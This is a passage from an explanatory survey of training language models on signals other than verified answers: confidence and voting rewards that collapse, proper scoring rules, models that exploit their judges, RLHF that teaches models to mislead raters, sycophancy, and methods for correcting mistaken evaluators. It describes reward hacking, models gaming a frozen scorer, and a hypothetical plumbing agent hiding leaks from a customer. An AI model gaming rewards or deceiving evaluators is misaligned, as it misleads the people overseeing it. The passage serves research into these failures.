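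In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with five rewards. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on the correct answers on three sets of competition problems, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of responses per problem, but nearly every setting ended in decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates, roughly four passes through the problems.

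The five rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token response earns 0.90 and a 100-token response earns 0.37.

The last two rewards averaged a measure of confidence over the tokens, and the models learned to repeat themselves. For example, if a response has 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 80 repetitive tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to about −0.11. The repetitive tokens raise it because they are easy to predict, but they don't improve the answer.

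*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure with self-certainty. In the run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average entropy of the model's token probabilities fell from 2.4 nats to 0.08 within 60 updates. The model's responses shrank from about 990 tokens to templates of about 100. By the end of training, it solved none of the arithmetic word problems in the GSM8K benchmark.

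Much of the apparent contradiction with Zhao and colleagues' results may come from when each group stopped training. Both groups used the same drift penalty and 7 responses per problem for their small models. At 128 problems per update, one pass through Zhao and colleagues' data takes about 59 updates, and in their comparison over two passes, accuracy stayed near its peak. Joarder and colleagues trained for up to 340 updates, and accuracy under self-certainty peaked after 40 to 60. The two groups still disagree about what happens just after the peak, where their learning rates may matter.

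### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by showing that these rewards sharpen the preferences a model starts with. Their main theorem concerns majority voting. Let $p$ be the model's probability of giving its majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the drift penalty. If training went all the way to the optimum for the current reward, the new probability would be

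$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta$ equal to 1, the probability of a majority answer rises from 0.40 to 0.64, then 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. Real updates go only part of the way, but by the theorem the probability still approaches 1 if each update increases it and the majority answer never changes. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct, so the model becomes reliably right about a problem if that answer is right and reliably wrong otherwise.

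To see this happen, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, 100 times over, using one of the entropy rewards instead of voting. On 22 problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Sharpening explains the early gains well. If the right answer has 60% of the votes on a problem, training can raise the model's accuracy there from 60% to 100%. But sharpening doesn't fully explain the collapse. A model that always gave its original majority answer would be about as accurate as a majority vote before training, which is usually more accurate than a single response. With sharpening alone, accuracy should level off instead of falling towards zero.

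The theorem's assumption that the majority answer never changes must therefore fail at some point, probably because the theorem treats each problem separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so what it learns from one can change its answers to the rest. Joarder and colleagues' run with a voting reward fits this explanation. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to zero between updates 120 and 140, and the model began to write long responses whose final answers nearly all agreed. Once a model has an answer it can give to any problem, it can earn the voting reward without solving the problem.

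### Why small sets of problems are safer

If the damage spreads from one problem to another, training on fewer problems should cause less of it. He et al. tested this by training models for 600 updates each on problem sets of different sizes. Models trained with majority voting on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. After training on 32 problems, the model had drifted about half as far from its starting point as after training on 512.

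A harder test used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model give the same wrong answers more consistently, as the theorem predicts, yet its scores on two sets of competition problems still improved. The improvement can't have come from correct answers, because there were hardly any. The model may have learned to write out solutions more consistently, which would help on problems where the answer it already favored was right.

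This makes majority voting a reasonable way to adapt a model to a small set of questions without knowing the answers. He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, and the model improved on those problems and on another competition. Voting also has a natural stopping point, because once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward and GRPO has no difference left to reinforce. Self-certainty has no such limit, since a model can always become a little more certain of its next token.

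### Code, and two rewards at once

Programming is harder for these methods because correct programs can look quite different from one another, which makes majority voting difficult. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested only rewards based on token probabilities. The researchers trained their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 6,753 programming problems with self-certainty or one of three similar rewards. Two of them had also worked on the 2025 self-certainty paper.

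All four rewards helped briefly. The best model reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, compared with 15.4% after 100 updates for a model rewarded for passing tests. But by then, the confidence-trained models' responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and after 200 updates the self-certainty model scored only 9.3%. In some runs, the other three rewards instead pushed responses up to the length limit. Training on a small set slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even when trained on the 279 benchmark problems themselves, the self-certainty model's accuracy fell from 16% to 10%.

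Jin and colleagues also checked whether confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. After 105 updates with the self-certainty reward, the model was more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than in the model trained on test results. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on maths, where self-certainty training gave the clearest separation. Stopping earlier or the switch from maths to programming could explain the difference.

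The decline becomes harder to reverse as training continues. When Jin and colleagues switched a self-certainty model to the test-based reward after 50 updates, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as one that had used the tests from the start. A model switched after 105 updates reached only 12.0%, because its responses to a given problem were by then so alike that GRPO had little to compare.

Joarder and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by rewarding both self-certainty and the share of sampled responses that gave the same final answer. Self-certainty alone can reward a short template whatever its answer, while agreement alone can reward rambling text that ends in a popular answer. Combining the two makes it harder for a model to earn a high reward in either way. The collapse came later, but accuracy still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between updates 240 and 260.

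They then added a penalty on changes to the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of entropy. The table gives each model's GSM8K accuracy at the end of training as a share of its best accuracy.

| Model | Updates | Correct answers | Self-certainty | Both rewards and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
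| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 99.0% | 80.9% | 97.8% |

The combined method lasts longer than self-certainty, but each figure comes from a single run. Joarder and colleagues claim only that it resists collapse over the periods they tested. The reward still doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so a model trained for longer might learn to satisfy both parts of it with wrong answers.

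### Scoring stated confidence against the truth

A model can also state its confidence in words, and the trainer can then score that statement against the correct answer. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same idea and subtracts the Brier score from a reward for being right. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $q$ be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

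$$R = c - (c - q)^2.$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when the model reports its true chance of being right, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The first term grows with accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. If it learns to be right 80% of the time, it can earn 0.64.

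Under self-certainty or voting, the model can earn more by becoming surer of the same answer. This rule lowers the reward as the model's stated confidence rises past $p$, so the only lasting way to earn more is to be right more often. The agent that thinks covers stop 85% of leaks earns 0.85 for a cover-up, before costs, when scored on its own belief. If someone opened the wall and scored its stated 85% by this rule, it would average 0.04 − 0.42 = −0.38.

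Both terms are necessary. The Brier penalty alone gives an honest model an average score of $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1, so a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier score, but may not with other proper rules. The logarithmic rule adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right then earns $p - H(p)$ on average, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of that chance. This is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65, so on hard problems the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0.

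Damani and colleagues observed this on a toy task in which the model has to predict the next "arm". With the logarithmic rule, it soon answered nearly every task by naming a nonexistent arm with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, it kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right. Its average Brier score was 0.22, close to the 0.226 it would have got by stating 34.4% confidence every time. It had learned how often it was right, but perhaps not which predictions were more likely to be correct.

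These rewards use the true state and ask the model to report a belief about it, so the trainer has to know $c$ and cannot use them to train on a question that nobody can answer. They could still help indirectly if a model that learned to state honest probabilities on checkable questions went on doing so elsewhere. A model also may not act on the belief it states. The cup-searching agents of Sin and colleagues still answered too early when they were rewarded for accurate statements about what they knew.

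### Judges that a model learns to mislead

When the reward comes from a judge, the model can exploit how the judge reads an answer. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a fixed copy of the original model scored the self-certainty of each response while the trained model changed. Around the 100th update, the trained model started appending a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised the copy's average confidence. Responses suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed.

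The fixed copy is like an evaluator who reads a dry photo the same way whatever the agent's policy. When Zhao and colleagues instead updated the scorer along with the model, the exploit didn't appear. Joarder and colleagues also computed self-certainty from the current model, but their models still collapsed, so an up-to-date scorer prevents some exploits but not others.

A judge does better if it can check the answer on its merits. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The model solved each puzzle and was then rewarded according to its own judgement, given in answer to a separate prompt, of whether its solution was right.

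After about 200 updates, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it learned to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the number of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model that already followed instructions well started above 60% accuracy and ended above 80%. The base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt, so this kind of judge isn't reliable in general. But the model still learned from a judge that was often wrong, which suggests that a judge's errors matter less when the model can't easily produce them on purpose.

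The best-known experiment with human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). Earlier work had used rewards that researchers had made easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human feedback also teaches models to mislead people, an effect they call U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended"). They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared their verdicts with the known answers, both before and after training.

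The comparison with known answers is needed because approval alone can't distinguish a better model from a more persuasive one. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and raters approve 35 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. After training, it still gives 50 of each, but raters now approve 40 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Approval has risen from 50% to 65% with no gain in accuracy, and the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, has risen from 30% to 50%.

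If each approval counts as an estimate of 1, this imaginary model also meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to its earlier version. The raters' average overestimate has risen from 0.15 to 0.25, and the score has risen too.

Wen and colleagues found the same general pattern in real raters. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) summarises their result as showing that training on human feedback can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The raters were conscientious and acting in good faith, but they had only a few minutes to judge an answer that looked right.

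A model can also raise its score without changing what the judge believes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study in which Sharma and colleagues analysed human preferences collected by Anthropic, an AI developer. Evaluators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's existing beliefs, and optimising a model for such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. If the customer already thinks the pipe is fixed, the agent can agree without needing to hide the leak.

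This tendency, called sycophancy, has also appeared outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering to be reliable. The withdrawal shows that users or staff can notice an extreme case, but not how often milder flattery goes unnoticed.

### What else could explain the results

The results of the experiments on confidence and on judges have a common cause. At first, the rewarded signal correlates with correctness, because models are often more confident in right answers and people often recognise them. Training then favours any responses that raise the signal, including incorrect ones. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

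However, the failures from training on confidence are easier to detect. Even someone who can't do the maths can spot a model that answers every question with the same 100-token template. He et al. and Jin et al. could track the decline partly through length and entropy, which can be measured without correct answers. A model that misleads its judges produces answers that look good to them, so the usual warning signs are missing. On this evidence, training on a judge's impression may fail less dramatically than training on confidence but still be more dangerous.

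One rival explanation of the collapses is that the models were too weak. The largest model in the studies by Zhao, Joarder and Jin had 14 billion parameters, and a better model's confidence might be worth reinforcing. He and colleagues found some support for this, since models that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from training on correct answers. For one of them, the DeepSeek model that Jin and colleagues used for code, the reward stayed accurate more than 80% of the time throughout training on maths. But size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. The DeepSeek model collapsed under Jin and colleagues' rewards, and in Joarder and colleagues' runs the 7B model failed completely by update 120.

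The training method could also explain the collapse. Zhao and colleagues' 7B model broke down at first too, and they fixed it with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem. In the code experiments, a drift penalty slowed the decline under self-certainty, while training three times on each batch of responses sped up the decline, with accuracy falling to 9.2% by update 103. Yet the same change, together with a looser limit on the size of updates, raised the accuracy of the model trained on test results to 17.7%. Whether more aggressive optimisation helps or does damage depends on whether the reward is right, so the optimiser affects how soon a model collapses but can't be the whole cause.

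The main doubt about the results with human judges is that raters had only 3 to 10 minutes. Someone with an hour and a computer would catch errors they missed, and the false-positive rate might fall a long way. More time would help with maths and code, where a patient reader can find the mistake in the answer itself. It would help much less with the leaking pipe, because the photo looks the same however long the customer studies it.

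## Using one party's belief to correct another's

An evaluator who can't see the full state can still give useful feedback if the learner knows what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training credits that approval to what the hand actually did. A learner that knew the evaluators believed they had seen a grasp could credit the approval to grasping instead, and so learn what people want from the mistaken feedback.

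### What feedback leaves open

Lang and colleagues work out how much a learner can infer in this way if it knows the evaluator's belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$. Feedback depends on the true returns $G$ only through the evaluator's estimates for the logs, $\mathbf{B}G$, so the learner can't detect any change to $G$ that leaves $\mathbf{B}G$ the same.

The pipe gives a small example. Leave out the costs, which the agent pays itself, and let the three columns stand for a fixed pipe, a hidden leak and a visible leak. The rows are the dry photo and the wet one:

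$$\mathbf{B}G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A strange customer might get nothing from a fixed pipe and 4 from a hidden leak. This customer would estimate a dry photo's value at 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and a wet photo's at 0. The two customers give identical feedback, but a learner that inferred the strange customer's values would cover every leak.

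The difference between the two sets of values is $(-1, 4, 0)$, which $\mathbf{B}$ turns into zeros. The set of all such vectors is the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$. Not every vector in it is a real possibility, because returns have to come from rewards on states. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that adds up a run's state rewards, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ the set of returns it can produce. Theorem 5.2 says that another return function $\tilde G$ fits all the feedback exactly when

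$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

for some constant $c$, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. Lang and colleagues call the set $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$ the ambiguity.

Whether the strange customer is a real possibility therefore depends on which rewards the learner considers. If a hidden leak may have a different reward from a visible one, the ambiguity contains every multiple of $(-1, 4, 0)$. If the reward depends only on whether the pipe leaks, the possible returns are $(a, b, b)$. The dry photo then scores $0.8(a-b)$ more than the wet one, so the observed gap of 0.8 means $a - b = 1$. No ambiguity remains, and the learner recovers the right value of a fixed pipe even though the person giving the scores overrates every cover-up.

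With that value, the learner scores the repair at 0.6 and the cover-up at 0.1. It can do this because it now bases the reward on the pipe, whereas no fixed reading of the photo could produce these scores. It still needs the success rate of each job.

If a deterministic camera makes two runs look alike, $\mathbf{B}$ has fewer rows than columns and therefore a nontrivial kernel. Noise can be less of a problem. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback determines the return if there are as many possible observations as runs, the matrix of observation probabilities is invertible, and the evaluator is a Bayesian who rules no run out. This holds even if the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw.

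It isn't enough that each state produces its own pattern of readings. In their counterexample, three states produce three possible readings with these probabilities:

| State | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Many readings of the same state would be enough to identify it. But C's row is the average of A's and B's, so if the evaluator starts with equal odds on the three states and judges from single readings, raising the values of A and B by 1 and lowering C's by 2 changes none of the evaluator's estimates.

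### Testing the correction

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on their two software examples, with a penalty $r$ of 1. The simulation was the same as in their tests of ordinary training, except that the learner also had the belief matrix.

| Example | Success rate | Evaluator's belief | Ordinary training | Corrected training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | $p_H = 0.5$ | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
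| CUDA | 10% | $p_H = 0.9$ | Attempts it and logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | $p_D = 0.9$ | Stops | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | $p_D = 0.1$ | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

The corrected method finds the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary training finds it in none. The corrected method fails in the fourth case because different values can produce the same feedback. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and the true total value is 11 either way. If the evaluator thinks the two versions are equally likely after seeing that log, values of 21 for the hiding version and 1 for the open one would produce the same feedback, because they also average 11, but an agent with those values hides its errors.

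The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, so the theory doesn't predict success there, and Lang and colleagues attribute the result to luck. The real evidence for the method therefore comes from the two NumPy cases. The silent log also has two explanations in these cases, stopping and a quiet success, but the states in the run where the agent stops also occur in runs with unambiguous logs. Feedback on those runs fixes the value of stopping at 0, counting from when Python is installed. When $p_D$ is 0.9, the evaluator scores a silent log at 4.5, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5, which is correct.

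The corrected agents don't look good to the evaluator they learned from. The agent that stops before a hopeless CUDA installation achieves 1, but the evaluator still reads its log as a probable hidden failure and scores it at −4.4. Anyone who uses this method has to be willing to trust a model of the evaluator's mistakes enough to deploy an agent that the evaluator itself would mark down.

So the model had better be right. Theorem 5.4 gives some reassurance when the ambiguity is zero. Let $\eta$ be a small bound on the error in the assumed belief matrix, and let $\mathbf{B}_r$ be $\mathbf{B}$ applied only to possible returns. The error in the inferred return then satisfies

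$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \eta\,\|G\|\;Q\!\left(\left\|(\mathbf{B}_r^T\mathbf{B}_r)^{-1}\right\|,\ \|\mathbf{B}_r\|\right),$$

where $Q$ is a polynomial of degree 5. Small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the return, and the resulting policy can't fall far short of the best one.

How small the learner's errors about the evaluator's beliefs must be depends on the inverse in the formula, which is large when the evaluator's estimates barely distinguish good runs from bad. In the pipe example with two possible rewards, the learner divides the gap between the two photos' scores by the probability it thinks the evaluator gives to the pipe being fixed after seeing a dry photo. If that probability is really 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.85, it values a fixed pipe at 0.94 instead of 1. If the probability is really 0.05 and the learner assumes 0.1, an error of the same size, it values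 a fixed pipe at 0.5.

The theorem does not help when some ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues give an example in which a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than simply maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$, the objective that ordinary training pursues. The learner also needs to know $k$, the Boltzmann model's parameter for how reliably the evaluator chooses, because an evaluator who cares twice as much and errs more can make exactly the same choices.

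It is also unclear how to obtain the matrix, since it depends on each evaluator's policy assumption and covers every possible run. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the few features they care about.

### A belief model that only has to be rich enough

Lang and Forré develop that suggestion. Each run $x$ has true feature strengths $\lambda_f(x)$, and an evaluator who sees $e$ believes in strengths $\varepsilon_f(e)$. The same weights $R_f$ determine both the true return and the feedback:

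$$G(x) = \sum_f \lambda_f(x)\,R_f, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(e) = \sum_f \varepsilon_f(e)\,R_f.$$

A learner that knows the features and the evaluator's beliefs can solve the second equation for the weights and put them into the first. In one of the paper's examples, a child, Alice, rates four stories, and the features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. One story has strengths of 1 for non-linear storytelling and 1 for moral lessons, and she rates it 1. Another has strengths of 3 and 2 for the same features, and she rates it 4. Those two ratings imply weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Her ratings of the other two stories give weights of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness, so four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story.

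The method can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose a programmer rates blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one block. If the programmer notices no flaw in the other blocks, the ratings carry no information about the weight on flaws, and the learner could end up rewarding them. If the programmer does notice a flaw in another block, the ratings determine that weight, even though the programmer still misreads the first block. This requires the learner to know which flaw the programmer missed.

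Lang and Forré accept that knowing that much about somebody's mind is unrealistic, and their main idea reduces how much the learner needs to know. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every pair of return function and feedback that the other allows. If the learner's model covers the evaluator's true one and has no ambiguity of its own, then every reward in the learner's model that fits the feedback also gives the correct return, so the learner doesn't have to find out the true belief model.

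For example, a customer may consider only whether a pipe is fixed, while the learner's model distinguishes a sound soldered joint from a sound clamped one. The learner's model covers the customer's because its two features add up to "fixed". In general, the learner's model covers the evaluator's if a single linear map turns the learner's features into the evaluator's and the learner's version of the evaluator's beliefs into the evaluator's actual beliefs.

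A richer model more easily covers the evaluator's true model, but it also leaves more ambiguity about the rewards. The paper shows this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator views from below, so mirror-image positions look the same. A model that lets these positions have different rewards covers the evaluator's true model. However, it also allows a reward of 1 for pressing the button in one position and −1 for pressing it in the mirror image, and these rewards cancel in all of the evaluator's feedback. Requiring equal rewards for mirror images removes the ambiguity. A designer therefore has to add enough features to cover the evaluator's concepts, and then enough prior knowledge to constrain the extra features.

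To build the covering model in practice, Lang and Forré propose adapting foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. They find sparse autoencoders encouraging because these tools map a language model's internal activity linearly onto features people can interpret. The proposal assumes that people value outcomes as a weighted sum of features, that the foundation model represents those features linearly, and that the same map works for both facts and beliefs. The last assumption is the strongest, because a model may represent "the pipe leaks" well but represent "the customer thinks the pipe leaks" poorly or in a different way. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and its support so far is theoretical.

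### Asking the agent what it knows

The agent already knows whether it repaired the leak or covered it, so the evaluator might ask it. Lang and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to modelling the evaluator, since an evaluator who could ask the agent about everything relevant would come close to seeing the full state.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why it is difficult to get true answers from a "reporter", a program trained to read the agent's internal state and answer questions about the world. The trainer asks the reporter questions that people can already answer and rewards it for giving the same answers they would.

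At least two reporters would do well in that training. One states what the agent believes, and the other states what a person would conclude from the available evidence. On jobs without a cover, the photo shows the truth, so the two always agree and the training can't favour either. They disagree on the first covered leak, where one answers 0.2 and the other 0.8. The customer needs a reporter for jobs like this.

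Adding some covered leaks to the training, and opening the wall to get the right answers, rules out a reporter that imitates someone looking at a photo. It doesn't rule out one that imitates someone who has opened the wall, and that reporter will fail on jobs where even an open wall misleads people. If the answers contain mistakes, training the reporter to agree with them favors the imitator. For example, if people get 5 answers out of 100 wrong and the agent knows the truth in every case, the honest reporter matches 95 of them and the imitator can match all 100.

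In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved. They also pointed out that if the trainer queries the agent, the trainer no longer has to model the evaluator's belief, but must instead find the agent's belief and translate it into human concepts. Lang and Forré's approach would need both a reporter for what happened and a reporter for what the evaluator thinks happened, as well as a way to tell which is which.

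Even a perfectly honest reporter only passes on the agent's belief, including any mistakes in it. But the customer could also ask whether the agent used a cover. A customer who knows about covers would learn more from that answer than from the agent's opinion of the result.

### Looking again later

Better evidence about the result avoids the reporter's problem, and the evaluator doesn't need it for every job. Lang and colleagues mention the option of mixing expensive full observations with cheap partial ones. Suppose the customer opens the wall after a random share $f$ of jobs and scores those correctly, but otherwise reads a dry photo as 0.8. On average the repair scores $0.42 + 0.18f$ and the cover-up scores $0.7 - 0.6f$. The repair scores higher once $f$ exceeds about 0.36, so the customer can leave almost two thirds of the walls closed. The agent must not be able to predict which walls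 will be opened, or it will cover up the leaks behind the others.

Delaying the rating can also take the place of an inspection. Suppose the customer rates the job in spring, when half of the hidden leaks have come through the ceiling, and still reads a dry result as 0.8. A cover-up now looks dry only 60% of the time and scores 0.48 − 0.1 = 0.38, while the repair still scores 0.42. The customer interprets the evidence no better than before, but the evidence itself is better because a leak is harder to hide for a whole winter than from a photo.

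Waiting that long is seldom practical in training. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) instead show evaluators a simulation of what happens later, and only then ask for their judgement. On tasks in which a model advises people, for instance on what to buy, they found that models trained this way served users' goals better than models trained on ordinary feedback.

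A shopper who rates the advice immediately has to guess whether the product will suit them, and the adviser can influence that guess by sounding confident. After using the product, even in a simulation, the shopper no longer has to guess, which explains the gain.

But the simulated outcome has to come from someone's model. If the customer sees a simulated winter drawn from the true success rates and rates what happened, the cover-up averages 0.1. If the outcomes come from the agent that trusts covers, the simulated pipe stays dry 85% of the time and the cover-up averages 0.75, the same score it gets under that agent's own belief. Simulated hindsight keeps the evaluator's judgement of outcomes but replaces the evaluator's forecast with the simulator's. This helps when the simulator's forecast is better informed than the evaluator's, and it works best when the designer wrote the rules of the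 environment, as Sin and colleagues did for their hidden-information games.

### Serving principals who disagree

When the parties disagree about the world and none of them has better evidence, none can correct the others. An agent can instead take all their beliefs into account. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study this for an agent that serves several principals, which may be people or organisations. They ask which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would look better to one principal without looking worse to another, with each judging by their own beliefs.

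When the principals share a prior, a theorem by John Harsanyi gives the answer. The agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with weights that never change. Critch and Russell show that this fails when the priors differ. Let $w_j$ be principal $j$'s initial weight and $P_j$ the probability that $j$'s model gives to the agent's observations so far, given the actions it took. A Pareto-optimal agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

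$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o_1,\dots,o_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\;\mathbb{E}_j\!\left[U_j \mid h_t, a\right].$$

The agent uses each principal's own model to predict how well an action will serve that principal, and it gives more weight to principals whose models predicted the observations better. Suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5, and the agent observes something to which the first gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A second observation with the same probabilities would move the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06.

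The proof shows that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is best in a combined problem, where a hidden coin toss decides at the start whose model and utility are real. The weights are the agent's belief about the result of that toss, which is why their update looks like Bayes' rule.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can't do this, because it always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake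 to the same person.

When everyone wants the same thing, as the designer and the customer usually do with a pipe, the theorem implies that the agent simply treats each party's model as a hypothesis. In the old building with corroded joints, suppose the designer thinks 90% of repairs hold, while a local plumber thinks 30% do. Both think replacing the section works 95% of the time. If the designer's model starts with a weight of 0.8, a repair has a combined 0.78 chance of holding and is worth 0.48, slightly more than the 0.45 for replacement. The agent repairs the first joint, which leaks at once. The designer gave this a probability of 0.1 and the plumber 0.7, so the weight on the designer's model falls to 0.36. Another repair is now worth only about 0.22, so the agent replaces the section.

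Here each party's belief is used to correct the others', and no one has to decide in advance whose is right. But, as with the merging of opinions, an observation doesn't change the weight on any party's belief if every party gave it the same probability.

This is more troubling when the parties have different utilities, because someone who predicts badly loses influence over the agent's goals as well as its beliefs. A tenant who knows nothing about plumbing would gradually lose any say in whether their own flat should be dry. Critch and Russell would reply that the tenant expected to gain from the arrangement when it began, as both sides of a bet do. They also note that the principals must be willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled, and someone who has just lost everything at stake may not be.

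The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's priors and have stopped learning from each other's disagreement. If Alice could still persuade Bob by showing him the recipe, they should discuss it before they bet. Critch and Russell leave methods for sharing such information to future work.

### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but economists have a well-known objection to the rule that an agent should do whatever everyone it serves prefers. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) calls the problem spurious unanimity, in which people prefer the same option because their disagreements about what is good and what is likely cancel out.

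In their example, two politicians consider a reform whose effects depend on which of two states is real. In state A the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in state B it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. The status quo gives both 0. Suppose Ann puts the probability of A at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2. Each expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so both support it. Yet in either state one of them gains 30 and the other loses 70, so they agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken.

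The cake bet has the same fault. An even split produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whatever the cake's colour, so we can tell that the bet reduces the total without knowing the colour. No shared probability could make both parties prefer the bet, because red and green would each have to be more than 2/3 likely.

This weakens the case for calling the result good for the principals, particularly if the agent knows more than they do and can tell who will lose. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is only about what the principals will accept given their own beliefs. Critch and Russell care about acceptance because they want companies and countries to find a shared AI system more attractive than racing to build separate ones, and people who disagree will judge the offer by their own beliefs.

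Kurata and Nakamura summarise earlier results in economics showing that a society with a single collective belief can both respect every unanimous preference and give weight to everyone's tastes only if everyone shares a prior. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this restriction because it never forms one belief to use for everybody.

The alternative, which Danan and colleagues proposed in 2016, is to respect agreement only where people's tastes over the relevant outcomes don't conflict. Ann and Bob's agreement on the reform would then carry no weight, but an agent that repairs pipes for people who all want them fixed would still have to respect their agreement. If people with the same values all prefer a repair, it is also the better choice under any weighted average of their beliefs, because expected value is linear in the belief.

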